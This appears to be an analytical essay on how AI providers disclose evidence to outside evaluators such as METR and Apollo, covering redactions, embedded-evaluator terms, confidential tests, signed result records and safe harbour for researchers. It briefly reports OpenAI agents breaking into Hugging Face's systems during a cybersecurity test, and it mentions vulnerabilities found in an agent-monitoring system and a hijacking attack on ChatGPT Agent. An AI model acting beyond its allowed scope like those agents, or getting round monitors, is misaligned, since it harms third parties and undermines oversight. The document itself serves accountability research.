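A company can also leave out evidence without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers an Anthropic report on the danger of its models automating AI research. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the details.

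In 2026 METR also tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, and wrote a private report for each company. Each company could decide which pieces of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says the companies had no editorial control over the public report.

The most difficult case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) states that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. However, OpenAI set the limits of the incident by defining the relevant period as 7–13 July (Greenblatt,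 2026).

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* adds that the visit was supposed to last two days but took six. The researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but said that in some drafting and redaction decisions they had considered the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

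METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies do give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Its caution about the report therefore shows that an auditor who needs a company's cooperation can feel pressure even when the company isn't paying. The same page labels each assessment as a partnership or as having "no company involvement". The three without company involvement cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could test without anyone's permission because their developers publish the weights.

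### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. But two people told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

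Later in October Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and access to its systems, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. OpenAI made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares four of the arrangements.

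| Provider and evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and practices | About the same systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
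| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, tests and results | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

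METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings. According to thezvi, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

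The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, although Altman had promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In many cases OpenAI can also approve the members of the evaluators' teams, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

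OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is reasonable for a pilot, but Anthropic's terms with METR are much closer to what both companies promised. Even METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models, so it probably couldn't compare their weights with an open model's. None of the announced assessments is about where a model came from.

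### Secrets, attacks and spoiled tests

Providers have good reasons to keep some information private. Anyone who gets the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and each organisation with access gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and, in a separate incident, probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Providers also fear that evaluators will take trade secrets to a competitor. According to Reuters, providers have discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

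These concerns justify strict control over weights and architecture, but they are a much weaker reason to withhold conclusions. An auditor can report that a feature makes a model evasive without publishing anything that would help a rival build a model. The decision is harder when a trade secret is also evidence of a risk, such as training data that caused a fault. METR's right to question Anthropic's redactions in public is a sensible compromise, since readers at least learn that something important is missing.

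Some findings would help attackers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought that nobody could exploit them, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI described this July 2025 work in a September post, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The example supports keeping a flaw secret until the provider has repaired it, but not permanently.

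A flaw that comes from an open base model is harder to handle. If one provider quietly repairs its closed model, the base and the other models built on it still have the flaw, and nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Tests can also lose their value once a provider knows them, but that is a better reason to hide the tests from the provider than to let it keep the results private. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see an evaluator's prompts. An auditor can also publish half the questions and hold back the rest. If a later model gets 95% of 200 published questions right but only 70% of 200 similar hidden ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the auditor has reason to suspect that the provider trained on the published half.

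The remaining argument is that a provider's staff can start repairing a fault sooner, because they know the system and don't have to negotiate over a report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that outsiders can add expertise and independence but says they cannot replace internal safety work. This is true, but staff can also miss things. METR reports that in three weeks one of its employees found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and that a similar exercise at OpenAI found new ones too. A provider can combine outside review with repair, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss, when it changed its tests after outside reviewers commented on them.

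Wider access creates its own risks. OpenAI reported that Irregular, a company that tests its models, had misconfigured a test environment meant to be isolated, so the models could reach the internet. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, so keeping tests in-house doesn't guarantee safety either.

### What others need from the findings

A provider that audits itself has a conflict of interest, and hiring an outsider may not remove it. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic and will receive direct payment for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. More established kinds of auditing have rules to limit such conflicts. Cen and Alur note that government agencies oversee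 financial auditors, and that the EU's Digital Services Act bars a firm from auditing the same large platform for more than ten consecutive years.

Publication also lets other researchers check whether a result is right. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Nair, 2026) tested models that plan how electricity grids operate. The researchers described the same grid in different ways, for example by renumbering its parts, and checked whether the predictions stayed the same. All 17 configurations failed at least six of the 13 tests. For one open model, the researchers traced much of the problem to the software that prepares its input, including an indexing bug. They could do this only because its developer had released the weights and code.

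Customers need published findings to choose between models. The joint evaluation of 2025, for instance, gave them a reason to prefer o3 to GPT-4o for a service that people might try to misuse. Regulators may need information that published reports leave out. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general claims that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court will need the company's internal records to judge that claim, but not all of those records have to become public.

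The evidence supports keeping weights, working attacks and some test questions confidential. It gives little support for letting a provider control an auditor's conclusions, the subject of the October dispute.

### Partial disclosure

A provider can send a sealed report to a regulator. The regulator can then ask for the underlying records and compare several companies without making trade secrets public. But customers have to trust the regulator to understand the report and act on it.

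Auditors can also publish the method but only a pass or fail result. Anyone can then try the method on open models to see how strict it is, but they cannot see by how much the closed model passed or failed. If the limit is a 10% fault rate, a model with a rate of 9.9% and one with a rate of 0.1% both pass.

Peng and Nair propose a third form for developers of closed models, in which the developer runs public tests internally and publishes a signed or hashed record of the results. A digital signature shows who issued the record. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Publishing it would expose a provider that later replaced the results with better ones, just as a published commitment to a model's weights would expose a provider that later swapped in different weights.

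Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the developer ran the tests properly or used the model that customers get. A developer could repeat a test and sign only the best result. If a faulty model has a 30% chance of passing each time, it has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Peng and Nair want the records to include failures and tests that did not apply, which would help if developers complied. A developer could also commit to the test plan and the weights before testing, and a proof system such as FlashProve could then link the model's replies to those weights.

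Coordinated flaw disclosure comes from computer security, where a researcher reports a security flaw privately and publishes it once the company has had time to fix it. Longpre and colleagues (2025) proposed extending this practice to all kinds of flaws in general-purpose AI, with standard report forms and a central body to pass each report to every company it affects. Their proposal would suit flaws in open base models particularly well, because the person who finds one usually doesn't know which closed models have inherited it.

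Readers also need to know how thorough an audit was. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, published a framework for this in January 2026. According to MINT Research, Brundage and his 47 co-authors defined four AI Assurance Levels and argued that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to non-public information. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. By this standard, Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI fall near the bottom of the scale.

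A single level cannot describe all of an auditor's access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed classification of access for tests of dangerous capabilities. They point out that evaluators often have too little access, information and time, and that the EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

### One finding at four levels of disclosure

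Suppose a provider has built a closed model on an open base model without naming the base. The provider's staff ask both models 200 questions about a territorial dispute. The closed model evades 76 of them and the base evades 82, while unrelated open models evade an average of 12. The staff find that the same feature is active in both models during evasive answers. Weakening that feature in the closed model cuts its evasions from 76 to 18. The staff conclude that the closed model inherited a political bias from its base.

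| Disclosure | What the provider releases | What a reader could verify |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | That the closed model evades such questions, if the reader thinks of asking them |
| Sealed report | The full results, to a regulator only | No more than before, unless the regulator confirms that it has a report; the regulator itself could demand the records and have someone repeat the tests |
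| Public method, pass or fail | The questions, the scoring rule, a limit of 10 percentage points above unrelated models, and the result, a fail | The result, by putting the questions to the closed model and to open ones |
| Full report | Also the name of the base, all the answers and the work on the feature | Almost everything, except the measurements inside the closed model |

A customer could use the published method to calculate the gap between 38% and 6% and confirm that the model exceeds the limit. But the customer would not know whether the bias came from the base model, the provider's own training or a hidden instruction.

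Naming the base model adds the most to a published audit, because a reader could download the model, look for the feature and check whether weakening that feature reduces the evasions there too. Other companies that have used the same base model would also know what to look for in their own models. Readers would still have to trust the provider about what happened inside the closed model, unless a contracted auditor had repeated that part of the work.

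If the provider repairs the model before publishing, customers can no longer reproduce the 76 evasions, so the provider should keep a dated version of the unrepaired model available for a while, or at least publish the saved answers. There is little reason to keep the finding secret after the repair. It contains no weights or attack instructions, and a provider's wish to hide the name of its base model is a weak reason not to tell customers about a bias in its product.

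### Auditors without an agreement

An outside auditor can usually publish without asking the provider, but must accept its terms of use to open an account. OpenAI's terms, for example, have forbidden customers to reverse engineer its models, bypass its safeguards or use their output to develop competing models. Asking a closed model and an open one the same ordinary questions is unlikely to break such rules, but working out a model's hidden dimension or running jailbreak tests might. The rule against competing models could even cause trouble for an auditor who trains an open model on a closed model's numbers to see whether the two models share an origin.

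A provider can stop an audit without going to court by closing the auditor's account. Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce images from well-known films.

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a "safe harbour" to researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. A company would promise not to sue these researchers or suspend their accounts. Legal protection alone isn't enough, because a researcher whose account is suspended can no longer query the model. A researcher's jailbreak attempts look just like an attacker's, so universities or another independent body could vouch for researchers in advance.

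More than 200 researchers have signed the evaluators' open letter, which also calls for protection from retaliation, according to Reuters. The EU's Code of Practice already bars its signatories from retaliating against independent evaluators who test their riskiest models after release and follow certain conditions. Signatories also may not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days. But the rule protects only evaluators whom the provider has admitted, so a customer who compares a closed model with an open one on their own initiative still depends on the provider's tolerance.
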